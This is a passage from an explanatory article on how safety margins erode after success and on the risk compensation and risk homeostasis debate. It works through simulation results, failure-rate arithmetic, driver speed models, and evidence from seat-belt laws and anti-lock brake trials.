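| Gap at which a whistleblower goes public | 0.72 | 0.56 | No disaster, with six rounds of whistleblowing |
| Effect of technical knowledge on industry standards | 1.0 | 2.0 | No disaster, but *C* ends at 0.45 and *L* at 0.43 |
| Trust that the industry regards as normal | 0.8 | 1.0 | A later and smaller disaster |
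| Effect of perceived risk on trust | 1.0 | 1.5 | A later but larger disaster |
| Safety at the start | 0.7 | 1.0 | Slower drift, with no other basic change |

The last row shows most directly what happens to a safety gain. Raising the starting level to the theoretical maximum is the largest one-off improvement the model allows, but it only slows the drift. Changing how the regulator responds to success works much better. If normal cooperation is 0.1 instead of 0.5, a trust of 0.9 lowers the target for the buffer to 0.89 rather than 0.44, so the regulator can come to trust the operator just as much without giving up the protection.

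Better standards alone barely succeeded. Failures stayed rare and trust stayed high, so the buffer was still shrinking when the simulation stopped, with *L* only 0.02 below it. Bhardwaj and Akkermans also tried three smaller changes together (normal cooperation of 0.2, a whistleblowing threshold of 0.65 and a standards effect of 1.5). These gave good results for the whole ten years and needed only one round of whistleblowing, at the end.

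### What the simulations assume

In *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, Morrison and Wears describe a simulation they built of Rasmussen's model. They put a safety system under pressure to improve its performance, and in a variety of scenarios it drifted until it was "flirting with the margin", at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. Rasmussen had made his argument in words and a diagram, where it is easy to overlook a missing step. Morrison and Wears showed that the forces he described, written as equations, can produce the drift he predicted.

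Both simulations assume pressure to perform, so neither can test whether real organisations feel that pressure or how strong it is. The confidence trap model also assumes that rarer failures increase trust, that trust reduces the buffer and that standards decay, so we would expect the margin to shrink. Bhardwaj and Akkermans chose values to make the main run resemble an Alaska Airlines disaster, and they acknowledge in their documentation that other values can make the model behave very differently.

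The simulations therefore can't show how often or how fast organisations drift, or what share of a safety gain they lose. They are useful for finding the link on which the result depends. In the confidence trap model, a regulator who set the buffer by engineering analysis and ignored the quiet years would have a cooperation value of zero, and the buffer would stay at its maximum however rare failures became. No simulation can establish whether real regulators behave that way.

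### Fine-tuning after success

Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argued in *Challenger* that repeated success had helped to cause the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew. Success changes what decision-makers believe about their chances of succeeding again, and people gradually get used to conditions that once worried them. Engineers and managers have different responsibilities and partly conflicting goals. As both groups try to learn from experience, they "fine-tune" the system. These adjustments lower the probability of success and continue until something serious fails.

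Suppose an engineer is unsure how much load a bracket will carry and makes it three times as strong as the best estimate requires. After 20 successful operations, a manager asks why the organisation is paying for strength it has never needed. The engineer has no failures to point to, so they agree on 2.5 times. After another 20 successes, the manager asks again, and the next bracket will be weaker still. Neither of them has been careless, since a manager's job includes cutting waste and an engineer should revise estimates in the light of new data.

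Fine-tuning consists of changes that people choose and can give a reason for, unlike the random changes in Rasmussen's model. It can also begin before anyone has crossed a limit, unlike marginal creep, because ordinary success is enough to make the existing protection look excessive. This makes it a particular danger for reliable systems, because they succeed so often.

The physicist Richard Feynman found similar reasoning at NASA when he served on the presidential commission that investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded seals in the shuttle's booster rockets and leaked past them. The shuttles had come back safely, and NASA took this as evidence that it could accept the damage. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion. The erosion meant that the equipment was behaving in a way nobody properly understood, so the damage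 could be worse on another flight.

The people who approved those launches gave more weight to the number of successful flights than to the eroded seals, although the erosion was direct evidence about the margin and the number of successes was little guide to how close the seals had come to failing. But Starbuck and Milliken, like Rasmussen, started from a disaster, so we can't conclude from their case that fine-tuning always continues until something breaks.

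### How little a clean record proves

A run of successes is weaker evidence than most people suppose, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. If each run of a system fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

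(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 1 in 1,000.

A record of 3,000 runs without a failure isn't enough to distinguish a system that fails once in 2,000 runs from one that fails once in a million. The worse system would produce such a record 22% of the time, and the better one 99.7% of the time. The record therefore favours the better system by about 4.5 to 1, but someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should still give an 18% chance to the worse one, which fails 500 times as often. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 clean runs, and showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes about three million.

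NASA declared the shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*. Four successes in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 53% per flight. (This uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is a poor approximation for so few flights.) When Challenger took off on the 25th shuttle mission, the upper bound on the failure rate was still about 12%.

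The same article mentions a report that the shuttle Discovery had 1,232 parts whose failure could each ruin a mission. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking, something would go badly wrong on 1.22% of flights. An agency running that risk would still have a 74% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, and its managers could easily come to think the risk was much smaller.

The more reliable a system is, the longer it takes to notice that dropping a check has made failures more common. Suppose a team carries out 1,000 runs a day with a system that fails once in 100 runs, so it sees about ten failures a day. If somebody drops a check and the failure rate doubles, the team sees about 20 failures the next day and will probably notice by the evening. Now suppose the system fails only once in 100,000 runs. The same doubling takes the team from one failure every 100 days to one every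 50. It would need 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to see 20 failures where it would have seen ten. By then people may have dropped several other checks.

The 3/*n* bound also holds only if conditions stay the same, and fine-tuning changes them. Suppose a system starts with a failure rate of one in a million. After every 1,000 clean runs, a manager halves the checking, which doubles the failure rate.

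| Runs so far | Failure rate on the next run | Chance that nobody has seen a failure yet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |
| 3,000 | 1 in 125,000 | 99% |
| 6,000 | 1 in 15,600 | 94% |
| 9,000 | 1 in 1,950 | 60% |
| 12,000 | 1 in 240 | 2% |

After 9,000 runs the system is 512 times as dangerous as it was at the start, but more often than not it still has a perfect record. If the manager applies the 3/*n* rule to all 9,000 runs, the upper bound is 1 in 3,000, which is lower than the true rate because most of those runs took place when the system was much safer. Strictly, the manager should restart the count after each cut, which would leave no clean runs under the current amount of checking.

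## What do risk compensation and risk homeostasis claim?

Rasmussen and Woods explained drift mainly through the pressures on organisations. Economists and psychologists have studied the same pattern in individuals, usually drivers, and disagree about how strong it is. Risk compensation is the claim that people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, whether a little or a lot. Risk homeostasis is the stronger claim that they keep adjusting their behaviour until their risk is back at the level they accept.

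Jackson (1991), in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, points out that few traffic researchers would deny compensation altogether. They argue about whether it is complete. If drivers use up a third of the benefit of better brakes, the other two-thirds still saves lives. If homeostasis is right, better brakes reduce accidents only until drivers adjust to them.

### Peltzman's economic argument

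The economist Sam Peltzman treated risky driving as something people buy. Driving fast gets them home sooner but raises their chance of dying. A padded dashboard makes a crash less deadly, so driving fast becomes less dangerous and people tend to do more of it, just as they usually buy more of something when its price falls. Peltzman called this good "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and recklessness. As Vrolix notes, Orr later added driving while tired or drunk, going out in dangerous weather and letting small children stand in the front seat.

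*Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) summarises Peltzman's 1975 model, in which a driver decides how long to spend on a journey and how much to spend on precautions. A safer car reduces the loss from each accident, but it also gives the driver a reason to hurry, which makes an accident more likely. The model does not determine which effect is larger, so a driver can end up both faster and safer than before. Peltzman's own statistics, however, suggested that the two effects had cancelled out on American roads.

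### Wilde's feedback loop

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist in Canada, went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), concluding that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the population's target level of risk. This is the amount of risk people are willing to accept in return for the benefits of driving.

Wilde describes the mechanism in full in *Accident Models* (2011), part of the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia. In this account, drivers compare the risk they perceive with their target level and change their behaviour to close any gap. They speed up or pay less attention when the road seems safer than they require, and take more care when it seems more dangerous. Everybody's actions together produce the year's accident rate, which then influences how dangerous driving seems to the people who survive.

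Wilde compares this to a thermostat. If somebody opens a window in winter, the room cools, the heating comes on and the temperature returns to its setting. A slow or insensitive thermostat lets the temperature swing more widely, but only a new setting changes the average for good. Similarly, Wilde expects a safety measure to reduce accidents for a while if drivers at first underestimate how well it works, and then to lose its effect as they learn.

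Wilde accepts that actual risk can stay above or below its target indefinitely if people consistently underestimate or overestimate it. In the same way, a thermostat whose thermometer always reads two degrees too high will keep the room two degrees too cold.

The usual example is Sweden's change from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries per head fell sharply at once, then returned to their earlier level over about a year. Wilde argues that drivers overestimated the new danger, took extra care, and relaxed when they discovered their mistake. This is good evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but weaker evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk, because anyone who drives carefully in an unfamiliar situation will drive normally again once it is familiar.

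To reduce accidents permanently, Wilde would change what people gain and lose by taking risks. An employer can reduce the benefits of risky behaviour or increase its drawbacks, or do the reverse for safe behaviour. For example, a delivery company that pays its drivers by the parcel gives them a reason to hurry, which it could remove by paying them by the hour.

### From one driver to a whole population

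Wilde's theory concerns the accident losses of a whole population, including injuries and economic costs. Jackson gives Wilde's formula:

*A* = *R* × *H* × *N*,

where *A* is the total loss, *R* is the average target level of risk, *H* is the average number of hours each person spends on the road and *N* is the number of people. If a million people each travel for 300 hours a year and accept an average loss of $2 an hour, they lose $600 million a year. Better roads don't appear in the formula, so they can't change the total unless they change one of its three terms.

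The formula counts losses per hour, so it allows losses per kilometre to fall greatly. If average speed rises from 50 to 75 km/h and people still lose $2 an hour, the loss per kilometre falls from 4 cents to 2.7. The long decline in American deaths per mile therefore does not refute Wilde. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, Wilde accepts that accidents per kilometre fell greatly during the twentieth century, but maintains that accidents per head showed no downward trend after allowing for periods of high unemployment.

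Wilde also applies the argument beyond roads, to smoking. If cigarettes were half as deadly but otherwise identical, he expects that smokers would smoke twice as many, so each smoker's risk would stay the same. Fewer people would quit and more would start, so smoking would kill more people. But he argues that the population as a whole will accept only so much danger, so people would cut back on other unhealthy habits and the total death rate from the way people live would hardly change.

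This requires people to keep track of a total that nobody shows them. Even on the roads, a driver who has an accident once in ten years could not tell from experience that the interval had grown to twelve. Wilde allows for a delay while news of a changed accident rate spreads, but doesn't explain in detail how individuals set their target or form their perception of risk. Vrolix cites Trimpop's related objection that a theory about a population's accident rate is hard to apply to individuals, whose own motives determine how they adapt.

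Jackson describes the disagreement between partial compensation and homeostasis as one about what drivers are trying to maximise. In partial compensation, drivers value safety alongside other things, so they keep part of a safety gain and trade the rest for those other things. In homeostasis, they try to match their perceived risk to a target, which the safety measure doesn't change. But Wilde says that people set the target by weighing the advantages and disadvantages of taking risks. A safer car changes the disadvantages, so it is not obvious why the target should stay the same.

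### How much of a safety gain would a rational driver use up?

Suppose a driver chooses a speed, *v*. An hour of the driver's time is worth *a*, so each kilometre costs *a*/*v* in time. Accidents cost *L* each, and the driver has *rv*^*k* of them per kilometre. Here *r* depends on how dangerous the car and the road are, while *k* measures how steeply risk rises with speed. Doubling the speed doubles the risk of an accident on each kilometre if *k* = 1, and multiplies it by 16 if *k* = 4.

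The total cost of a kilometre is

*a*/*v* + *rLv*^*k*.

Driving faster reduces the first term and increases the second. At the cheapest speed, going slightly faster would save exactly as much in time as it would add in accident losses. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−*a*/*v*² + *krLv*^(*k*−1) = 0, so *v* = (*a*/(*krL*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

If we put this speed back into the accident term, the accident loss per kilometre is proportional to *r*^(1/(*k*+1)).

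Suppose a driver values an hour at $20, and the cheapest speed for that driver is 80 km/h when *k* = 4. An engineer then halves *r*.

| | Speed | Time cost per km | Accident loss per km | Total cost per km | Accident loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old car | 80 km/h | 25.0 cents | 6.3 cents | 31.3 cents | $5.00 |
| Safer car, same speed | 80 km/h | 25.0 cents | 3.1 cents | 28.1 cents | $2.50 |
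| Safer car, cheapest speed | 92 km/h | 21.8 cents | 5.4 cents | 27.2 cents | $5.00 |

The driver goes 15% faster, and accident losses per kilometre fall by 13% instead of the expected 50%. The offset share is 74%. (Evans and Herman also measured 74% in their experiment at a crossing, but that is a coincidence.)

The driver is still better off. Keeping the old speed would have cut the total cost to 28.1 cents, and the driver sped up only because that cut it further. This holds for any value of *k*, since the driver could always have kept the old speed and the whole safety gain.

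The offset share depends on how steeply risk rises with speed. These are the results of halving *r* for different values of *k*:

| *k* | Rise in speed | Fall in accident loss per km | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 29% | 41% |
| 2 | 26% | 21% | 59% |
| 4 | 15% | 13% | 74% |
| 9 | 7% | 7% | 87% |
| 19 | 4% | 3% | 93% |

As *k* grows, the offset share approaches 100%, even though the driver's speed changes less and less. When *k* is large, risk is small up to a certain speed and then rises very steeply. The driver of the old car stays just below that speed. The safer car raises it slightly, the driver speeds up to match, and almost none of the safety gain remains. So the more sharply risk rises near the limit, the closer ordinary self-interest comes to producing homeostasis.

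### The same driver, measured by the hour

The last column of the table contains a surprise. The driver lost $5 an hour to accidents in the old car and still loses $5 an hour in the safer one. To get the loss per hour, we multiply the loss per kilometre by the speed:

*rLv*^(*k*+1) = *a*/*k*.

The hourly loss does not depend on *r* or *L*, so in this model an engineer cannot change it by making the car safer. For the same driver making the same choice, the offset share is 74% per kilometre and 100% per hour.

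This explains why a target that comes from weighing costs and benefits might stay the same after a safety measure. It also weakens one argument for homeostasis, because the driver in the calculation has no target level of risk, yet the accident rate per hour behaves exactly as Wilde predicts. A constant hourly rate is therefore not enough to show that people regulate risk with something like a thermostat.

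The hourly loss does change with *a*, the value of the driver's time. *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* (Wilde, 1994) reports that road deaths per head in seven countries rose and fell with the economy from year to year. Wilde interprets this to mean that people accept more risk when driving brings them more money and pleasure. The calculation gives a similar result without assuming a target level of risk, because people whose time is worth more have more reason to hurry.

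The figure is exactly 100% only if *k* is the same at every speed. If risk rises more steeply at higher speeds, the hourly loss falls as the driver speeds up. The yearly loss also depends on what the driver does with the time saved. A driver who travels the same distance as before has 13% lower accident losses, while one who drives for the same number of hours goes 15% further and has the same losses as before.

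### When other people bear the loss

So far, the driver has borne the full loss from every accident. If the driver instead bears only a share, *s*, of the loss, and insurers or other road users bear the rest, the driver minimises *a*/*v* + *srLv*^*k*, and the total accident loss per kilometre is proportional to *s*^(−*k*/(*k*+1)).

With *k* = 4, a driver who bears a tenth of the accident loss causes about 6.3 times as much loss as one who bears all of it. In the example with the old car, speed rises from 80 to 127 km/h and the accident loss from 6.3 to 39.4 cents per kilometre. The driver pays only 3.9 cents of that, less than before, and other people pay the other 35.5. The driver's choice is still rational, but it leaves people as a whole much worse off.

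Economists call this moral hazard when insurance causes it. Vrolix explains that insured drivers have less reason to be careful, and that the insurer cannot see how carefully each of them drives. If it could, it might charge the fast driver enough to make driving at 127 km/h unattractive.

A similar problem arises when a device protects only the people inside the car. If it halves their losses and the driver ignores everyone else, the driver again goes 15% faster. With *k* = 4, losses per kilometre fall by 13% for occupants but rise by 74% for pedestrians. Peltzman thought he had found this shift of losses from drivers to pedestrians, although real drivers do care about hitting people.

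### What the calculation leaves out

Real drivers do not know *r*. Suppose they believe that a device has cut their risk by 75% when it has cut it by only 50%. With *k* = 4, they speed up from 80 to 106 km/h, and accident losses per kilometre rise by 52%. The whole gain disappears even if they believe the risk has fallen by 58% rather than the actual 50%.

In this model, the offset share per kilometre is always below 100% when drivers judge the risk correctly, so safety measures never backfire. The economist Kip Viscusi reached a similar conclusion in 1984 with a model close to Peltzman's. He thought the conditions for a net loss were hard to meet, but conceivable if people misjudge the probability of an accident.

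Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz modelled people who judge very low and very high risks fairly well but underestimate those in the middle. Making the environment safer can draw these people into the middle range, where they take much more risk than they intend and end up worse off. A regulator could then help them by making the environment less safe, which would push them back toward risks they judge better. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz prove that such cases can exist, but not that they are common.

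The calculation also assumes that drivers can choose any speed. If the police strictly enforce a limit of 80 km/h, the driver of the safer car stays at 80 and keeps the whole safety gain, unless they take the extra risk in another way, such as following other cars more closely. Wilde expects this kind of substitution. Habit can also reduce the offset, because someone who has driven the same road at the same speed for twenty years may keep to that speed in a new car.

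### Rasmussen's alternative

Rasmussen agreed that people often adapt to a safety measure in ways that cancel it out, but doubted that they were responding to risk. Rasmussen thought that people stay close to the boundary where they would lose control, and judge how close they are by the feedback they get from the task. A driver can feel the tyres begin to slip or see the car in front getting closer, but can't feel a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The result may look like "a kind of 'homeostasis'", but it does not require anyone to know the accident rate.

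Rasmussen found support in Taylor's observation that drivers try to keep their arousal constant. If the road becomes too undemanding, they speed up to make it more interesting. Taylor concluded that traffic safety is hard to improve beyond a certain limit.

These explanations lead to different predictions about airbags and brakes. In the speed calculation, halving the loss from each accident (*L*) has the same effect as halving the number of accidents (*r*), so drivers should respond to an airbag as much as to better brakes. If Rasmussen is right, they should respond mainly to the brakes, because an airbag doesn't change how the car feels until it crashes. His account also implies that people will be tempted to drive faster in a car that feels easier to control, even if it is no safer.

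Lund and O'Neill suggested in 1986 that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that reduce injuries, because the first kind often gives them immediate feedback. Vrolix cites later comparisons that support this. The difference favours Rasmussen's explanation, although Wilde could reply that drivers with airbags don't think about them and so never perceive a lower risk.

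### When to expect compensation

Hedlund was less concerned with which theory is right than with predicting when people will compensate. Vrolix summarises four conditions from Hedlund's review:

- **People notice the measure.** They are unlikely to respond to a stronger beam hidden inside a car door. They are more likely to respond to studded tyres, which they can feel gripping the road.
- **It affects them.** The measure may make the task easier, change their attitude or make them feel safer. It may also simply be uncomfortable, like a motorcycle helmet for some riders.
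- **They have a motive to change.** A driver who is late for work has a use for extra speed. A driver out to enjoy the scenery may not.
- **They are free to change.** Driving leaves people a lot of freedom, because the police enforce most traffic laws only loosely. A worker on a machine that runs at a fixed speed has much less.

Hedlund expects little or no compensation if any of these conditions is missing. A hidden improvement can therefore keep its full benefit even when drivers are in a hurry, and so can an obvious improvement if drivers can't go faster. The conditions help predict whether people will compensate, but not what share of the benefit their compensation will offset.

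Elvik, adapting earlier work by Bjørnskau and Amundsen, added that people are more likely to adapt to a measure if they had already adapted to the hazard it removes. Drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will probably speed up when it is widened, whereas drivers who never noticed the danger have no extra caution to give up. Elvik also expects more compensation when the engineering change is larger, for instance when a road gains a much longer line of sight.

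### Can anyone test risk homeostasis?

Elvik thought both theories were too vague about how people adapt, which made them extremely difficult to test. The problem is worse for homeostasis because nobody can observe a target level of risk directly. Suppose a country makes seat belts compulsory. If accident losses stay the same, a supporter of homeostasis can say the target has not changed. If losses fall by 30% and stay there, the supporter can say the target must have fallen. Anyone who infers the target from the accident rate can explain every possible result, so no result counts as evidence for the theory.

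The theory can also explain a contrary result in other ways. Drivers may not have adjusted yet, may consistently misperceive their risk, or may be taking the missing risk somewhere else, like the people in the cigarette example. Jackson points out that even a fall in deaths does not show that total losses have fallen, because the theory also counts injuries and economic costs, some of which researchers had no way to measure.

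Leonard Evans tried to test risk homeostasis theory against seven sets of traffic data and concluded that researchers should reject it. Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis*, replied that the seven cases did not justify such a bold conclusion, arguing that the first case was not inconsistent with the theory and that the second was in error. This answers some of Evans's evidence, but a critic could fairly ask what data *would* have been inconsistent with the theory.

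Wilde has a better answer to that question. The target lies outside the feedback loop, so researchers can identify things that should change it, such as rewards, penalties or the state of the economy, and predict the result. A reward for driving without accidents should reduce accidents for as long as it lasts, while a new guard rail should not. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, Wilde cites a 1989 review by McAfee and Winn in which every study found that incentives or feedback improved workplace safety, at least in the short term. But this does not show that engineering fails, and most theories of behaviour would also predict that people take more care when they are paid to.

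Jackson tested both halves of the prediction in a driving simulator. Thirteen men and eleven women each drove four ten-minute sessions. The speed limit was high in some sessions and low in others, and Jackson fined the drivers for exceeding it. Jackson also charged them either 50 cents or $2 for causing an accident. As Wilde predicted, the drivers had more accidents when the charge was lower, and the speed limit made little difference.

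The effect of the accident charge does not distinguish homeostasis from Peltzman's theory. In the speed calculation with *k* = 4, a driver facing a fourfold rise in the cost of an accident would have 67% fewer accidents per kilometre, even without a target level of risk. The result for the speed limit is more informative, since Wilde predicts that people forced to slow down will take risks in other ways. But each of the 24 people drove for only 20 minutes under each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed the modest difference between the limits that partial compensation would produce.

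Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, also used a simulation. They found that when they changed the risk built into the environment, people overcompensated in some driving behaviours. Hoyes et al. counted this as support for the theory, but homeostasis strictly predicts an offset share of 100%, so a share of 120% would contradict it as much as one of 80%. Overcompensation in one behaviour fits the theory only if people become more careful in another, and researchers would have to measure both to find out.

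To test risk homeostasis fairly, researchers would need to decide beforehand how to measure loss per hour and how long to give people to adjust. They would also need to check separately whether incentives or the economy had changed. If people noticed the safety measure and judged it correctly, and their hourly losses still fell and stayed down, that would count against homeostasis. Partial compensation is much easier to study, because researchers only have to compare what people do with and without the safety measure.

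## How much of past road safety gains did drivers use up?

Comparing drivers with and without a safety measure is hard in practice because researchers can count deaths after a new law or type of brake was introduced, but have to estimate how many people would have died without it. A modest error in that estimate can hide a large reduction in deaths, and most disputes about road safety are about this estimate.

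### Peltzman's projection

In the mid-1960s the United States began to require seat belts, padded dashboards, dual braking systems, stronger windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns. Peltzman tested the effect of these standards with accident data from 1947 to 1972. According to Vrolix, Peltzman used the years before regulation to project how many people would have died in later years without the standards, allowing for alcohol, young drivers, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a general trend. Actual deaths were no lower than the projection, which implies an offset share of 100%.

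*Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in *Reason* magazine, reported that fewer drivers were dying but that accidents and pedestrian injuries had risen far above what he would have expected without the safety standards. His study had met a hostile response, mainly from road safety campaigners. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), a summary for a Washington think tank, made the milder claim that the evidence was consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

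The figure of 100% depends heavily on how many deaths the model projects without the standards. Suppose 50,000 people die in a year, and engineers expect the standards to prevent a fifth of all deaths. If the model projects 50,000 deaths, the standards appear to have saved nobody, and the offset share is 100%. If the correct projection was 60,000, the standards saved 10,000 of the expected 12,000 lives, and the offset share is 17%.

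*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt Peltzman's equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. It also argued that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. His conclusions about young drivers did not match the accidents they actually had.

Other economists repeated the analysis with more data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the series to 1981 and allowed for car weight, the share of trucks in traffic, and the amount of driving on rural roads and motorways. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

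Three estimates for the same group of standards therefore put the share of the safety benefit that drivers used up at 100%, well below 100%, and roughly zero. The two later estimates are based on better data, and both indicate that the standards saved many lives. They don't settle whether drivers used up a small part of the benefit or none of it.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts offer a cleaner test because they protect only the people wearing them. If belts make drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise, and the protection belts give their wearers can't mask that rise.

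Britain made wearing seat belts compulsory in the front seats on 31 January 1983. Parliament asked Harvey and Durbin to measure the effect, and they analysed monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984. Vrolix reports that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about the reason because other things could have changed at the same time.

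American states passed seat belt laws in different years, so researchers could compare states with and without one. Evans and Graham (not Leonard Evans) used data from all 50 states for 1975 to 1987. Deaths among car occupants fell by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted. But in states where police could fine people for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for something else, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%.

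Even with these percentages, seat belt laws would save many more people than they killed, because far fewer people die outside cars than inside them. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) gives annual totals of roughly 35,000 deaths among occupants and 5,000 among other people. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would save about 2,800 lives a year. An 8.7% rise in the other deaths would add about 435, for an offset share of 16%.

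Cohen and Einav doubted even this offset. They had data on seat belt use in each state from 1983 to 1997, and they showed that the answer depends on how researchers analyze them. The table gives the change in deaths per mile when belt use rises by a tenth.

| Method | Car occupants | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all states and years directly | +1.1% | +1.5% |
| Compare each state with itself over time | −0.5% | −1.1% |
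| Use only the changes in belt use that laws produced | −1.3% | −0.4% (not clearly different from zero) |

The top row links higher belt use to more deaths inside cars, probably because people wear belts more where driving is dangerous rather than because belts kill them. Comparing each state with itself over time removes the lasting differences between states, but drivers may still buckle up more in a dangerous year. Cohen and Einav's last step therefore uses only the increase in belt use that followed a new law. Some earlier studies had found that belts increased deaths outside cars, but Cohen and Einav could reproduce that result only with the crudest method.

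Their estimate for people outside cars is too imprecise to rule out some harm. At the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, raising belt use from 68% to 90% would lead to about 280 more deaths a year among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In the same version of the model, the increase saves somewhat under 1,500 occupants, so the added deaths would offset at most about a fifth of the benefit.

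The study also contains a larger gap. The federal government expected the same increase in belt use to save 5,536 lives a year, but Cohen and Einav estimate 1,500 to 3,000. Measured against the government's forecast, the offset share is between 46% and 73%. But the forecast may have been too high, in which case drivers may not have changed their behaviour at all. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, and they have fewer crashes in which a belt could protect them. Leonard Evans allowed for this in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* and found that deaths fell by close to the expected amount.

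Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. Most of their estimates show no increase in deaths outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, a switch from weak to strong enforcement was associated with more of these deaths in three of four versions of the analysis. Some compensation therefore remains possible, but nobody has found enough of it in 37 years of data to cancel the benefit.

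Studies of individual drivers are more mixed. In Streff and Geller's go-kart experiment, people who began without a belt drove faster once they put one on. On a 105-kilometre motorway route in the Netherlands, Janssen found that people who did not normally wear belts sped up when required to wear them. In a follow-up, they were still driving faster and tended to follow more closely. Leonard Evans cites another track study that found no consistent change in speed, and observers in Newfoundland saw no riskier driving after a belt law there. Perhaps some new wearers do drive a little faster, but the effect is too rare or too small to show up clearly in national road deaths.

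### The Munich taxi trial

Ordinary brakes can lock the wheels in an emergency stop, which makes the car slide and prevents the driver from steering. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) prevent the wheels from locking. On test tracks, cars with ABS stopped in shorter distances and avoided obstacles better. In 1986, Langwieder used German crash records to predict that fitting ABS to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

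Researchers in Munich tested in real traffic whether ABS would fail to reduce accidents in the long run, as risk homeostasis predicts. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS, so careful and reckless drivers could not sort themselves into different cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986 (*Improved safety through improved technical measures*).

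The drivers with ABS had slightly more accidents, though the difference was small enough to be chance. They had fewer accidents of some types and more of others, especially on slippery roads. They also drove faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced other people to act suddenly to avoid a crash. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much ABS would help in certain conditions.

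Measured by number of accidents, drivers used up about 100% of the safety gain from ABS. Leonard Evans argues that they used up less of it when measured by total harm, because the accidents that ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented. But Vrolix reports that a later one-year analysis of the same company found no difference in severity.

The estimate of 100% is also imprecise. The expected benefit was only 10 to 15%, and a trial needs about 1,500 crashes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction of 10%, so ABS could have prevented a few per cent of crashes without the researchers detecting it. The change in driving style is stronger evidence of compensation than the accident count. A similar difference appeared in Norway, where taxis with ABS on the road between Oslo and its airport followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds and taxis without it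 by 2.8.

### Did ABS change behaviour in ordinary cars?

Drivers may need to experience the benefit of anti-lock brakes (ABS) before they start to use it up. Munich's taxi drivers spend all day on the road, and many of them must have felt ABS working on snow, but other drivers may rarely brake hard enough to notice it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lent people instrumented cars for two months, with ABS working for one month and ordinary brakes for the other. It found no significant difference in speed, following distance or lane changes. In a Canadian experiment with 81 drivers, Grant and Smiley showed some of them how much control ABS gave them, and those drivers then took curves faster than drivers who had not seen it.

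The crash records of private cars look similar to the results of the taxi trial. NHTSA found in an early evaluation that cars with ABS hit other vehicles less often on wet roads, but ran off the road more often, usually rolling over or hitting something. An Australian study of crashes from 1987 to 1998 found a similar mix of effects and no net change in risk.

Some of the lost benefit of antilock brakes (ABS) may have causes other than riskier driving. Evans and Gerrish studied two-vehicle collisions in five American states. On wet roads, ABS made a driver 32% less likely to run into the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react, so these extra rear impacts could happen even if drivers with ABS drove as before. On dry roads, cars with ABS were 23% more likely to run into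 a moving car ahead, which is harder to explain unless their drivers were going faster or following more closely.

Drivers may also have used the new brakes badly. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory found more accidents among women and older men driving cars with ABS, even among those who understood the system. One possible explanation was that younger men could press the pedal harder. Panicked steering is another possible problem. A driver who turns the wheel sharply will slide straight ahead if the wheels are locked, but may steer a car with ABS off the road. Neither problem is risk compensation, but a researcher who only counted crashes would include both in the offset share.

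Drivers also used up part of the benefit of other improvements they could feel. In icy conditions, Swedish drivers with studded tyres took bends faster than drivers without studs, but Rumar and colleagues calculated that those with studs still had a larger margin against skidding. The offset was partial, like the 74% offset that Evans and Herman measured for stronger acceleration.

### When driving becomes more dangerous

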